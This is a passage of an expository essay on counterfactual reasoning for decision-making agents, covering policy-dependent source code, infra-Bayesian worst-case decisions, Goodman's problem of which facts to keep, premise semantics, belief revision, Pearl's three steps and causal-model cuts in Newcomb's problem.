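As an invented example, suppose a delivery robot running A took the left path and found it wet. The chance of rain was 20%. Rain makes the left path wet 90% of the time, and without rain it is wet 10% of the time. The right path floods whenever it rains. To work out what would have happened on the right, the modeller proceeds as follows:

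1. Condition on the wet path. The chance that it rained rises from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.
2. Replace A with A′, which goes right.
3. Run the model again with the new chance of rain. The robot meets a flood with a probability of about 69%.

The answer draws on what the robot learned on the left path, and nothing in it requires A to go right.

When the robot has read its own program, the smallest change to that program is not quite enough. A′ returns Y in the robot's original situation, where it had just read "A". But a robot running A′ would read "A′", and A′ would then behave like A, which may well take X. This happens in the third row of the table above, where the robot differs from A only in what it does after reading "A" and ends up taking X. The modeller can either widen the exception so that A′ also returns Y when it reads its own code, as in the fourth row, or leave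 the reading as "A" and accept that it is false in the imagined world.

The timing of the replacement also matters. If A′ takes over before Omega examines the agent, Omega predicts what A′ will do, and in Nesov's problem the agent pays. If A′ takes over only at the moment of choice, Omega's prediction is still about A. The prize on heads is then the same whatever the agent does, so the agent refuses to pay.

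Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which doesn't mention its program. Philosophers call such a supposition a centred proposition, because it concerns who the agent is and not only what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares instead keep the agent certain that it follows functional decision theory, whatever it supposes. Schwarz presumes they have a reason for this but says they don't give it. If the agent chose otherwise, it might not be following the theory, but he doesn't see why that would matter.

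Schwarz and Taylor both replace an impossible supposition with a possible one about the agent. Taylor's robot supposes that its entire policy is different, whereas Schwarz's agent supposes only that its choice in a single problem is different. This should make little difference in Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent supposes it was already the kind of agent that makes that choice when the predictor studied it.

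Supposing something about oneself can also have fewer consequences than supposing something about a mathematical function. Schwarz describes someone who is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory had meant not having children, this person might never have existed, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory, they should have children. Someone who supposed only that they were the kind of person who remains childless wouldn't automatically be supposing that their father had remained childless too. But they might still treat their own character as evidence about his, which would bring back some of the problem.

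Schwarz offers this suggestion as a simpler way to state a view he rejects. He would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Which other program, and where it came from

Taylor made this proposal because counterfactual nonrealism made it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. A commenter objected that the proposal doesn't solve this problem. Many programs take Y, and if nothing determines which of them the robot would have been running, there is still no definite answer about what would have happened. Taylor agreed that the choice of program is underdetermined, but replied that this doesn't matter in most decision problems. In some others, Taylor said, one can assume a family of programs, though a theoretical problem remains.

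The choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill is an easy case, because every program that takes the ten gets $10. Newcomb's problem is almost as easy if the predictor cares only about which boxes the program takes. Troll Bridge is hard because the troll cares why the agent crosses, and two programs can cross for different reasons.

The change also has consequences for the past. If the robot runs B but its programmers wrote A, the imagined world is inconsistent again, and Demski suspected that the proposal only pushed the problems further back. Taylor answered that a robot that finds it is running B should also expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something led them to do so. Tracing the change back eventually requires different laws of physics, different initial conditions, different random events, or a different answer to the question of which agent in the world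 the robot is. Taylor admitted that nobody had worked this theory out. Its advantage over logical counterfactuals is that it doesn't run into a contradiction.

Demski's most serious objection is that these consistent worlds may be too different from the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left always gives a reward of 10, right would give 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world where a program with the same experience goes right anyway. The most plausible such world may be one where right gives 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that exists only in the imagined world.

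Suppose, for example, that among the worlds where the agent's program goes right, the agent receives 5 in 90% and 100 in 10%. The expected payoff of going right is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. That is more than the 10 it gets for going left, so a 10% share of high-payoff worlds is enough to make the agent go right, and it receives 5.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a worse version of the same problem. If an agent that is supposed to always maximise some value goes right, then either going right does maximise that value, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual requires the first possibility, which is the strangest. It is much easier to believe that the agent was never a pure maximiser. An agent that plans to go right on the hundredth turn should therefore expect to discover that its source code isn't that of a pure maximiser.

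Demski thought this missed his point. The world may be plausible enough, but its payoffs still have little to do with the decision at hand. He imagined a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where the Nth program goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. If about a tenth of these programs are in unusually rewarding worlds, the first such program should appear by around N = 10. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, it is in the position where that program would go right. It goes right too, because going left would prove that it isn't the program in the rewarding world. As a result, it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time.

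He acknowledged that this outcome was far from obvious. The least certain part is why the agent would keep going right once it had received only 5, since that payoff should be evidence that it isn't in the rewarding world. But even a single mistake would be awkward for the proposal, because the agent already knew the payoffs of left and right.

Taylor compared the case to the smoking lesion, where an action is evidence of something about the agent that the action doesn't cause. Each odd exception in a policy makes it more likely that an unusual process produced the agent. Policy-dependent source code will probably have much in common with evidential decision theory. Demski came to find the approach more plausible but still expected it to fail on his example.

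Replacing A with A′ avoids the strange payoffs because everything outside the program stays the same, including the payoff for taking the right path. But it cuts the program off from its history, since nobody in the imagined world wrote A′. Taylor's fuller version keeps the history consistent but risks changing the payoffs. Replacing only the program seems better for most decisions, because an agent choosing a path needs to know where the path leads, but doesn't usually need to know how it might have come to have a different program.

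Demski also raised a difficulty about the agent's mathematical knowledge. If an updateless agent set aside everything it had worked out by reasoning, as well as its observations, it would have no grounds for trusting its beliefs about which programs produce which policies. Taylor's agent therefore ignores its observations but keeps its mathematical knowledge. Demski partly liked this, because every attempt to treat mathematical and empirical uncertainty alike had failed, except updating on everything. But treating them so differently still felt wrong to him.

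### Judging a policy by its worst case

Another commenter on Taylor's argument thought that quasi-Bayesianism, now called infra-Bayesianism, had essentially solved the problem of counterfactuals. The usual guarantees for ordinary Bayesian agents require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, much like the grain of truth that Meulemans and colleagues assume. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, connects the difficulty of meeting this condition to the fact that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself.

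An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It consists of a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't say how likely each one is. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expected value of a quantity f under such a set Ψ as

E_Ψ(f) = the lowest value of E_μ(f) for any distribution μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second lever.

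To model predictors, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post in the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, adds the predictor's forecast of the agent's policy to the state of the world and assumes nothing about what that forecast is. If the agent then does something the forecast rules out, the model treats this as a logical contradiction and stops. The post works with losses, so the worst case is the highest loss, and a run that stops adds no loss. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the loss is 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000.

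| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. Two of the four cases are contradictions of the kind that caused problems for Taylor's robot, but the agent never draws conclusions from them. The model gives them the best possible score, so they can't count against any policy.

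Taylor saw a close similarity to policy-dependent source code. For the robot, learning "my source code is A" is much like learning "Omega predicts that I will do whatever A returns". When Taylor's robot compares policies, it imagines reading different source code under each one, while the infra-Bayesian agent imagines different forecasts. The commenter partly agreed, because the worst case that the agent considers depends on its policy. In the formal definition, the problem also specifies the probabilities of the next observation given the earlier observations and the agent's whole policy. Taylor needed this dependence on policy after dropping linear interactive causality.

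A reader of another introduction to infra-Bayesianism asked how this differs from evidential decision theory with zero probability for wrong forecasts. The two make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the loss is 0 for gaining $10,000, about 0.99 for gaining nothing, and 1 for losing $100. If the agent's policy is to pay, an accurate forecast gives an expected loss of 0.5. An inaccurate forecast gives a contradiction when Omega asks for money and a loss of 0.99 when it doesn't, for an average of about 0.495, so the worst case is 0.5. If the policy is to refuse, the worst case is an accurate forecast, with a loss of 0.99. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, whereas an evidential agent that has seen the coin refuses.

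The two theories also disagree about whether to pay a blackmailer. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who knows whether there are termites, sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying costs $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites and prevents no damage in the other 1%, so it loses $10,990 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, a policy that loses $10,000 on average.

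The rule fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. The best policy is to take only the full box and collect $1,000,000. But if Omega predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never sees a full one and nothing contradicts the prediction. The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty box, and the agent may as well plan to take both.

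*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem lacks it if some bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. The post states that when the condition holds, the agent's worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss achievable in the real problem as rounds accumulate or the agent gives later rounds more weight. Adding a little noise to a problem can restore the condition. If Omega fills the box by mistake with probability ε per round, an agent that takes only the full box will eventually contradict the wrong forecast. The chance that no such mistake has occurred after n rounds is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for ε = 1% is below 1% after 500 rounds.

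The commenter's claim that infra-Bayesianism behaves like updateless decision theory in all Newcomb-like problems is therefore a little too strong. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes infra-Bayesianism as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that it can run as code. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation realizability and decision* asked why one shouldn't just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless choice. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main benefit is not needing a true hypothesis.

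Appel and Kosoy proved a bound on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns. In each round the agent takes a decision, which may be a whole policy for an episode, and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis limits the distributions that the outcome may come from, and an adversary may choose among them. Regret is the gap between the reward that the best decision would guarantee under a true hypothesis and the reward that the agent gets. With S states, A actions and episodes of length H, the bound on total regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. An earlier bound grew faster, with T to the power of 2/3.

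An agent with low regret under every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. This explains the remark by Taylor's commenter that the most optimistic hypothesis is decisive. The agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis, but it can still take advantage of the one with the highest guarantee. The upper and lower bounds don't match, and the algorithm behind the result is not computationally efficient.

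Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. One test has a safe world and a risky one, where the lever with more frequent rewards can also bring a loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe and always took the best-looking lever had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right starting probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

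They also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque one, and predictors of varying accuracy. Taking one box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to one box at that threshold. But the predictor received the agent's policy directly, and the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The agent had nothing to learn, so the test does not show whether an agent could discover from experience that something is predicting it.

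## Editing the stock of facts before reasoning starts

Policy-dependent source code avoids a contradiction by changing one fact about the robot, namely which program it runs. The commenter who sorted the responses to Taylor into schools favoured a more general method. Before a reasoning engine starts work, someone edits its knowledge base, the set of statements it takes as premises. To work out what would have happened if a vase had not been broken, they delete "the vase is broken" and whatever implies it, then add "the vase is not broken". The engine can then use ordinary logic, because its premises never contradict one another.

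Editing the facts first removes the need for logics that tolerate contradictions, but someone has to choose the edits. The commenter acknowledged that there are often many possible edits, which can lead to different answers. Philosophers have been looking for the right edits since the 1940s.

### With and without the edit

The commenter's example is "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". Suppose, as an illustration, that the knowledge base contains four statements:

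1. The vase is broken.
2. The floor is wet.
3. If the vase is broken, the floor is wet.
4. If the vase is not broken, the floor is not wet.

If we add "the vase is not broken" and delete nothing, the engine can use line 4 to prove the expected answer, that the floor is not wet. But line 2 is still there, so the engine can also prove that the floor is wet and, by explosion, that the floor is on fire. The commenter's sentence comes out true, but so does every other sentence about what would have happened.

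Deleting line 1 isn't enough. According to line 4, the floor is wet only if the vase is broken, so lines 2 and 4 together still imply that the vase is broken. One of them has to be deleted too.

- If we delete line 2, the engine proves from line 4 that the floor is not wet, and the commenter's sentence is true.
- If we delete line 4, line 2 remains and the floor is still wet, so the sentence is false.

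Both edited knowledge bases are consistent, and logic gives no reason to prefer either. Most people would delete line 2, because the floor is wet only as a result of the vase breaking. But this reason comes close to assuming the answer, since it amounts to saying the floor would have been dry if the vase had not broken.

### Goodman's problem

Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, raised this difficulty with a match that nobody strikes. It seems true that if someone had struck the match, it would have lit. This relies on many other facts, such as the match being dry and the room containing oxygen, so someone who supposes that the match was struck has to keep those facts. They can't keep every fact except that nobody struck the match, because one of the remaining facts is that it didn't light.

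Keeping every fact that is logically compatible with the supposition doesn't work either. A match can be struck and fail to light, so this rule keeps the fact that the match didn't light. Chateaubriand (2011) describes the result. The expected answer relies on the law that, roughly, a well-made, dry match lights when struck. It follows that if a well-made match is struck and doesn't light, it isn't dry. Someone who keeps the fact that the match didn't light, and gives up the fact that it was dry, can therefore conclude that the match would have been damp if it had been struck.

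Facts can also pass the test separately but fail it together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, one fact is that a room is dark, and another is that it would be dark only with the match unstruck. Someone could strike the match consistently with either fact alone, but not with both.

Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition, meaning those that would not have been false if the supposition had been true. But this definition uses one counterfactual to explain another, which Chateaubriand calls "obviously circular". Goodman saw the circularity and knew no way to remove it.

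Even a long list of ordinary facts may not make the definition unnecessary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is making sure that no fire starts, and would strike the match only if it were wet. The match is dry, there is plenty of oxygen, and the laws of nature are the same as before. Yet it now seems false that the match would have lit if someone had struck it. A list of facts apparently gives this answer only if it includes "if someone struck the match, it would be wet", which is another counterfactual.

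### Premise semantics

Frank Veltman and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed Goodman's approach into what is now called premise semantics. On this view, a counterfactual is true if its second half follows from the supposition together with suitable further premises, which the context of the conversation partly determines.

In Kratzer's version, the context supplies some statements that the reasoner must keep and others that it should keep as far as possible. The reasoner takes the supposition and all the required statements, then adds as many of the others as it can without creating a contradiction. There may be several ways to do this, and the counterfactual is true only if its second half follows in all of them.

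Suppose that lines 1 to 4 of the vase example are all negotiable. The reasoner can keep lines 3 and 4, which makes the floor dry, or lines 2 and 3, which makes it wet. Neither "the floor would have been wet" nor "the floor would not have been wet" follows in both cases, so neither counterfactual is true. If the two general rules are non-negotiable, the reasoner must drop line 2, and the floor would have been dry. Kratzer's theory explains how the answer depends on what the reasoner refuses to give up. It assumes that context determines what is non-negotiable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports complaints that nobody has explained how.

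Veltman later proposed a more definite procedure for deleting a fact. The reasoner finds a smallest set of facts that, together with the general rules, fixes all the others, then removes just enough facts from this set that the rest no longer imply the unwanted fact. If there are other smallest sets, the reasoner does the same with each. The reasoner then considers every case that fits the supposition, the rules and what remains of at least one of these sets.

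An example by Pavel Tichý shows why Veltman's procedure is better than keeping as many facts as possible. Jones always wears his hat when it rains, and otherwise wears it at random. Today it is raining, so he is wearing it. Would he still be wearing it if it weren't raining? Someone who kept every fact they could would keep the fact that he is wearing it and answer yes, which sounds wrong. In Veltman's procedure, the smallest set includes the rain but not the hat, because the rain determines that he wears it. Removing the rain therefore leaves open whether he is wearing it.

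Katrin Schulz found a case where the procedure can delete the wrong fact. A light is on exactly when switches A and B are both up. At the moment, A is up, B is down and the light is off. We expect the procedure to conclude that if B had been up, the light would have been on. But "A is up" and "the light is off" together imply that B is down, so they form one of the smallest sets. To stop the implication, the reasoner may delete either of them. If it deletes "A is up", it has to consider a case where B is up, A is down and the light is still off, so it can't reach that conclusion.

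According to Schulz, the light depends on switch B, but switch A does not. When B's position changes, the reasoner should therefore drop only the facts that depend on it. The reasoner can't make this distinction using logic, because the inference from the light and switch A to switch B is valid. Schulz concluded that the reasoner needs a causal model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a different example among the successes of Veltman's procedure. You decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and it seems true that you would have won if you had bet. But you win exactly when you bet and the coin lands heads, just as the light is on exactly when both switches are up. If the procedure may delete the position of switch A, it should also be able to delete the way the coin landed, so it seems to succeed in both cases or fail in both.

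### Contracting before adding

Research on belief revision concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something inconsistent with them. A common rule, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, breaks the change into two operations. To accept p, the agent first contracts its beliefs until they no longer imply that p is false, and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where K is the agent's set of beliefs, * is revision, ÷ is contraction and + is addition. This has the same form as the commenter's prescription.

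Learning something new and supposing something counterfactual may require an agent to delete different beliefs. The philosopher Ernest Adams illustrated the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because everyone knows somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. A person who learns that Oswald was innocent gives up the belief that he did it but still believes that Kennedy was murdered. A person who wonders what would have happened if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy sets both beliefs aside, because Kennedy's death depended on what Oswald did.

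The vase example works the same way. Someone standing on a wet floor who discovers that the vase is intact should keep line 2 and give up line 4, because something else must have wet the floor. Someone who knows that the vase broke and imagines that it hadn't should keep line 4 and give up line 2. Both face the same contradiction and follow the same rule of contracting first, but they are trying to answer different questions, which can't be identified from the words "the vase is not broken".

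### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals uses the direction of causation to decide what to delete. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, adapt it to a knowledge base of "if" rules without probabilities. They follow Pearl's three steps, which were also used earlier for the delivery robot: infer background circumstances that explain what happened (abduction), intervene to make the supposition true (action), and see what follows (prediction). In their version, the intervention also blocks any rule that would restore the old fact.

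The main example is a forest fire. A storm brings lightning, and its wind blows dry leaves onto the ground. Lightning starts a fire if there are dry leaves on the ground, and a barbecue can also start one. There has been lightning, there are leaves on the ground, and the forest has burned. The question is whether it would have burned without the lightning.

Suppose the reasoner explains these observations by a storm and no barbecue. The storm and the rule "a storm brings lightning" together imply lightning, so the reasoner must drop one of them to suppose there was no lightning. Pearl's method keeps the storm and blocks the rule. The wind still blows the leaves down, but nothing sets fire to them, so the forest would not have burned. Deleting the storm instead would also remove the reason for the leaves to fall, although their falling doesn't depend on the lightning.

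Pereira and Saptawijaya block the rule without removing it from the program, because the change is only hypothetical and the program might need the rule later to justify its conclusions.

The observations also fit an explanation with both a storm and a barbecue. If the reasoner adopts that one, the barbecue still starts a fire after the intervention, and the forest would have burned anyway. The verdict therefore depends on which explanation the reasoner adopts as well as on where it intervenes. Pereira and Saptawijaya call the choice of explanation a pragmatic issue and suggest settling it with constraints or preferences, such as a preference for explanations that assume as little as possible.

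A reasoner who already knows what causes what can use Pearl's steps to answer Goodman's question about which facts to keep. An intervention changes the effects of the altered fact but not its causes. In the switch example, an intervention that raises switch B turns the light on and leaves switch A alone. But some philosophers, including Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, read the equations of a causal model as basic counterfactual claims. If they are right, the method only derives complicated counterfactuals from simple ones. That may be enough for an engineer, but Goodman wanted to explain counterfactuals in terms of something else.

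### Four answers about one floor

An invented example shows how much depends on the edit. A cat is in the room with probability 0.2. If it is there, it breaks the vase with probability 0.9 and, independently, spills a glass of water with probability 0.5. Only the cat can break the vase, and the floor gets wet if the vase breaks or the glass spills, but not otherwise. The vase is broken and the floor is wet. How likely is it that the floor would have been wet if the vase had not broken?

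Only the cat breaks vases, so the broken vase shows that the cat was there. Pearl's steps keep that fact, set the vase to unbroken and ignore the link between the two. The floor is then wet only if the cat spilled the glass. The wet floor is not evidence either way about the spill, because the broken vase would have wet it anyway, so the answer is 0.5.

Adams proposed a different rule for counterfactuals, which takes the probabilities a person had before learning that the supposition was false and conditions them on the supposition. Here, those are the probabilities from before anyone saw the vase. The chance that the cat is there and leaves the vase alone is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the chance that there is no cat is 0.8. Given an unbroken vase, the chance that the cat is there is therefore 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024. The cat spills the glass half the time, so the chance of a wet floor is about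 0.012.

A reasoner could also forget what the broken vase showed about the cat, then set the vase to unbroken by an intervention. The unbroken vase isn't evidence about the cat either, so the cat is there with its original probability of 0.2, and the answer is 0.1. A reasoner who deleted only the statement about the vase and kept the wet floor as a fact would have to conclude that the cat spilled the glass.

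| Edit | Chance that the cat was there | Chance of a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cat and the wet floor | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the cat, set the vase to unbroken | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forget the evidence, set the vase to unbroken | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Forget the evidence, learn that the vase is unbroken | about 0.024 | about 0.012 |

All four calculations are consistent, and each uses the same facts about cats, vases and glasses. We can put aside the answer of 1 because it keeps a puddle that came from the vase. The other three answer questions someone might reasonably ask. An owner who wonders what would have happened if a cushion had caught the vase should keep the cat among the facts and answer 0.5. An owner who thinks "if I had come home to an unbroken vase, the floor would probably have been dry" is imagining an evening when there was most likely no cat, so 0.012 is about right.

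Philosophers call this second kind of reasoning backtracking, because it changes the causes of the imagined event as well as its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thrill-seeking but not suicidal friend who sits on the edge of a roof and then steps away. It seems reasonable to say that the friend would have died if they had jumped, but also that they would have jumped only with a net in place, and so would have survived.

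Adams's rule seems to give the wrong answer for the coin. Before the toss, the probability of winning a bet on heads was 1/2, but once the coin has landed heads, it seems certain that you would have won. Dorothy Edgington amended the rule to also allow facts learned later, as long as they are causally independent of the supposition. The coin would have landed the same way whether or not you bet, so the probability rises to 1. It is less clear how the amendment applies to the cat. The state of the vase had no effect on whether the cat was there, which suggests keeping the cat's presence as a fact and answering 0.5. But the cat did affect the vase, so the two are not causally independent in every sense. If that is enough to exclude the cat's presence, the answer stays at 0.012.

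### Design freedom or a missing theory

The commenter described the number of possible edits as design freedom and was not much troubled by it. Someone building a machine can decide what its counterfactuals are for and choose the edits accordingly. The commenter found this account good enough for work on the safety of advanced AI. A philosopher of language who wants to know what counterfactual sentences mean might instead look for some kind of Occam's razor that picks out the right edit however the facts are represented.

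Two examples from the philosopher W. V. Quine give reason to doubt that such a razor exists. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he might have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether we keep the weapons of the 1950s or Caesar's own. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, either Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. Quine doubted that any fact could settle which. David Lewis accepted the examples but concluded only that counterfactuals depend on context, since people easily understand either remark about Caesar in a suitable conversation.

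Lewis also made the best-known attempt at a general rule by saying which possible worlds count as most similar to ours. At first he relied on the everyday idea of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the button to launch his missiles, there would have been a nuclear war, although a world where a short circuit stopped the missiles would be much more like ours. Lewis answered with a ranked list of priorities. The first is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to match actual history exactly over as large a region as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

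This list gives the right answer about Nixon, and for the vase it suggests keeping the cat, because history matches exactly until just before the vase breaks. But it has trouble with the coin, which lands after the moment when you would have bet. By the list's standards, its landing heads should count for little, yet people hold it fixed. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. Michael Morreau has since used Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences to argue that there is no satisfactory way to combine different similarities into one overall ranking.

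The rule "change as little as possible" is no safer. Suppose that a light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and that both are now up. Lucas Champollion and colleagues considered the sentence "if the switches were not both up, the light would be off", which people don't find true. The smallest change lowers one switch, and lowering either one turns the light off. A rule of least change therefore makes the sentence true, because it leaves out the case where both switches are down and the light is on. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter describes a very general problem for theories based on interventions: the supposition often contains too little information. For example, "not both up" doesn't specify which switches to move.

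The smallest edit may depend on how the facts are written down. If the knowledge base contains the single line "the vase is broken and the floor is wet", deleting that line also removes the wet floor, and the engine concludes that the floor would have been dry. If the same information takes up two lines, as it did above, the wet floor can remain. A theory can use facts or propositions as premises instead of sentences. That avoids differences of wording, but one must still decide whether the broken vase and the wet floor are one fact or two.

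The commenter's relaxed attitude is reasonable for a designer who knows what the answers are for, but it doesn't mean that any consistent edit will do. Suppose the vase's owner is considering buying an unbreakable one, and each wet floor costs $100. With the present vase, the floor gets wet with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 per day. With an unbreakable one, the probability is 0.1, because the cat may still come and spill the glass. The new vase saves $9 a day on average. A machine that used Adams's figure of 0.012 would estimate the saving at almost $18 and might pay nearly twice what the vase is worth, because that figure wrongly assumes that an unbreakable vase keeps the cat away.

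Here the designer can tell which edit is right because it matches what buying the vase would do. The designer uses the purpose of the decision, instead of the philosopher's razor, to choose the edit. To do this, the designer must be able to say what an action would do, which is easy for buying a vase and much harder for a robot's choice of its own action.

### When the deleted fact is a theorem

The broken vase is an ordinary fact, but Taylor's robot also has to deal with the result of a computation. Suppose that its knowledge base contains the following:

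1. The robot runs program A.
2. The robot takes whichever action its program returns.
3. A, given the robot's observations, returns X.
4. The robot takes X.

To suppose that the robot takes Y, we have to delete line 4 and at least one of the first three lines, which together imply line 4. Deleting line 1 means supposing that the robot runs a different program, as in policy-dependent source code. Deleting line 2 means supposing that the robot's body does something its program didn't order. Either edit produces a consistent story, because lines 1 and 2 are ordinary facts about the robot. Deleting line 2 has the same drawback as in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who has studied A still expects X.

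Deleting only line 3, the edit that seems to correspond to a logical counterfactual, runs into Bunthut's rederivation problem, because an engine that can run A will prove line 3 again. The prescription is to delete whatever implies the unwanted fact, which here includes some of the rules of computation or arithmetic.

The older theories are little help here. In the usual theories of belief contraction, logical truths can't be removed, because every set of beliefs implies them. In premise semantics, a supposition that contradicts itself or the non-negotiable premises can't be consistently combined with those premises, so every counterfactual that begins with it is trivially true, as in the other standard theories.

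We could edit the axioms themselves. Multiplication of whole numbers follows from two rules: n × 0 = 0, and n × (k + 1) = (n × k) + n. To accommodate the earlier invented supposition that 7 × 8 is 54, we could delete the second rule. The engine could then no longer prove that 7 × 8 is 56, but it couldn't work out 3 × 4 either. We could instead keep the rule and make an exception for 7 × 8. The engine would then calculate 7 × 9 as 54 + 7 = 61, while 9 × 7 would still be 63, because that calculation never uses 7 × 8. If we want the order of the numbers not to matter, we need more exceptions, and each of them changes further products. The supposition doesn't determine where to stop.

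The rule with an exception is at least consistent, but the operation it defines isn't multiplication. Likewise, a program edited to return Y is no longer A. Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak's theory of counterfactuals about logical impossibilities fits this well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that when such a counterfactual is not trivial, its "if" clause changes the meaning of some of the words and so describes something possible. On this view, someone who seriously asks what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54 is asking about a different operation under the old name.

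If that is right, editing first solves the problem of contradictory premises by replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, but it leaves open which possible one to use. Knowing the causes was enough to choose between a few facts about cats and puddles in the vase example, but it doesn't help with a theorem, because nothing caused 7 × 8 to be 56. The commenter's claim to have a good enough account of logical counterfactuals is therefore plausible for designers who can always change an ordinary fact about the agent, but weaker where other things in the agent's surroundings depend on the same theorem. For example, a machine elsewhere that runs A on the same observations will also return X, and whoever edits the knowledge base has to decide whether to change that result too.

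## Where to cut a causal model of a decision

The question about the second machine running A also arises when we edit a causal model instead of a list of facts. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it. Variables that depend on it can then change, and everything else stays the same. To evaluate its own options this way, an agent has to include itself in the model and choose where to cut the causal chain from its program to its movements.

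### Newcomb's problem with two cuts

In a causal model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's program produces the act and also influences the predictor's forecast. The predictor studies the program to make the forecast, which determines whether box B contains the million. The payoff depends on the contents of box B and on the act. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast, because the predictor makes the forecast and leaves before the agent acts.

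Let g be the choice that the program makes, f the forecast and a the act. The model breaks their joint probability into three factors:

P(g, f, a) = P(g) × P(f | g) × P(a | g).

The forecast matches g with probability 0.99, and the act always matches g. An intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the other two factors unchanged.

Cutting the model at the act deletes P(a | g). The forecast's probability stays the same, so box B is equally likely to hold the million under both options.

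Cutting the model at the program's output deletes P(g). The forecast and the act both still depend on g, so the totals are the same as those calculated earlier for functional decision theory.

| Cut | Chance of the million (only B / both) | Value of taking only B | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, if the agent is sure its program takes only B | 0.99 / 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Act, if the agent is sure its program takes both | 0.01 / 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
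| Program's output | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If the model is cut at the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. If it is cut at the program's output, taking only box B yields $979,000 more on average, and it remains the better choice whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

An agent that cuts at its program's output becomes almost sure that it will take one box and that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it still won't switch to taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, because it evaluates switching by the same method. It imagines its function returning "both", and in that scenario the box is probably empty.

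### What each cut supposes

Cutting the model at the act means supposing that the agent's body does something other than what its program outputs. A wiring fault could cause this, so the supposition contradicts no theorem, even for an agent that has already run its own program.

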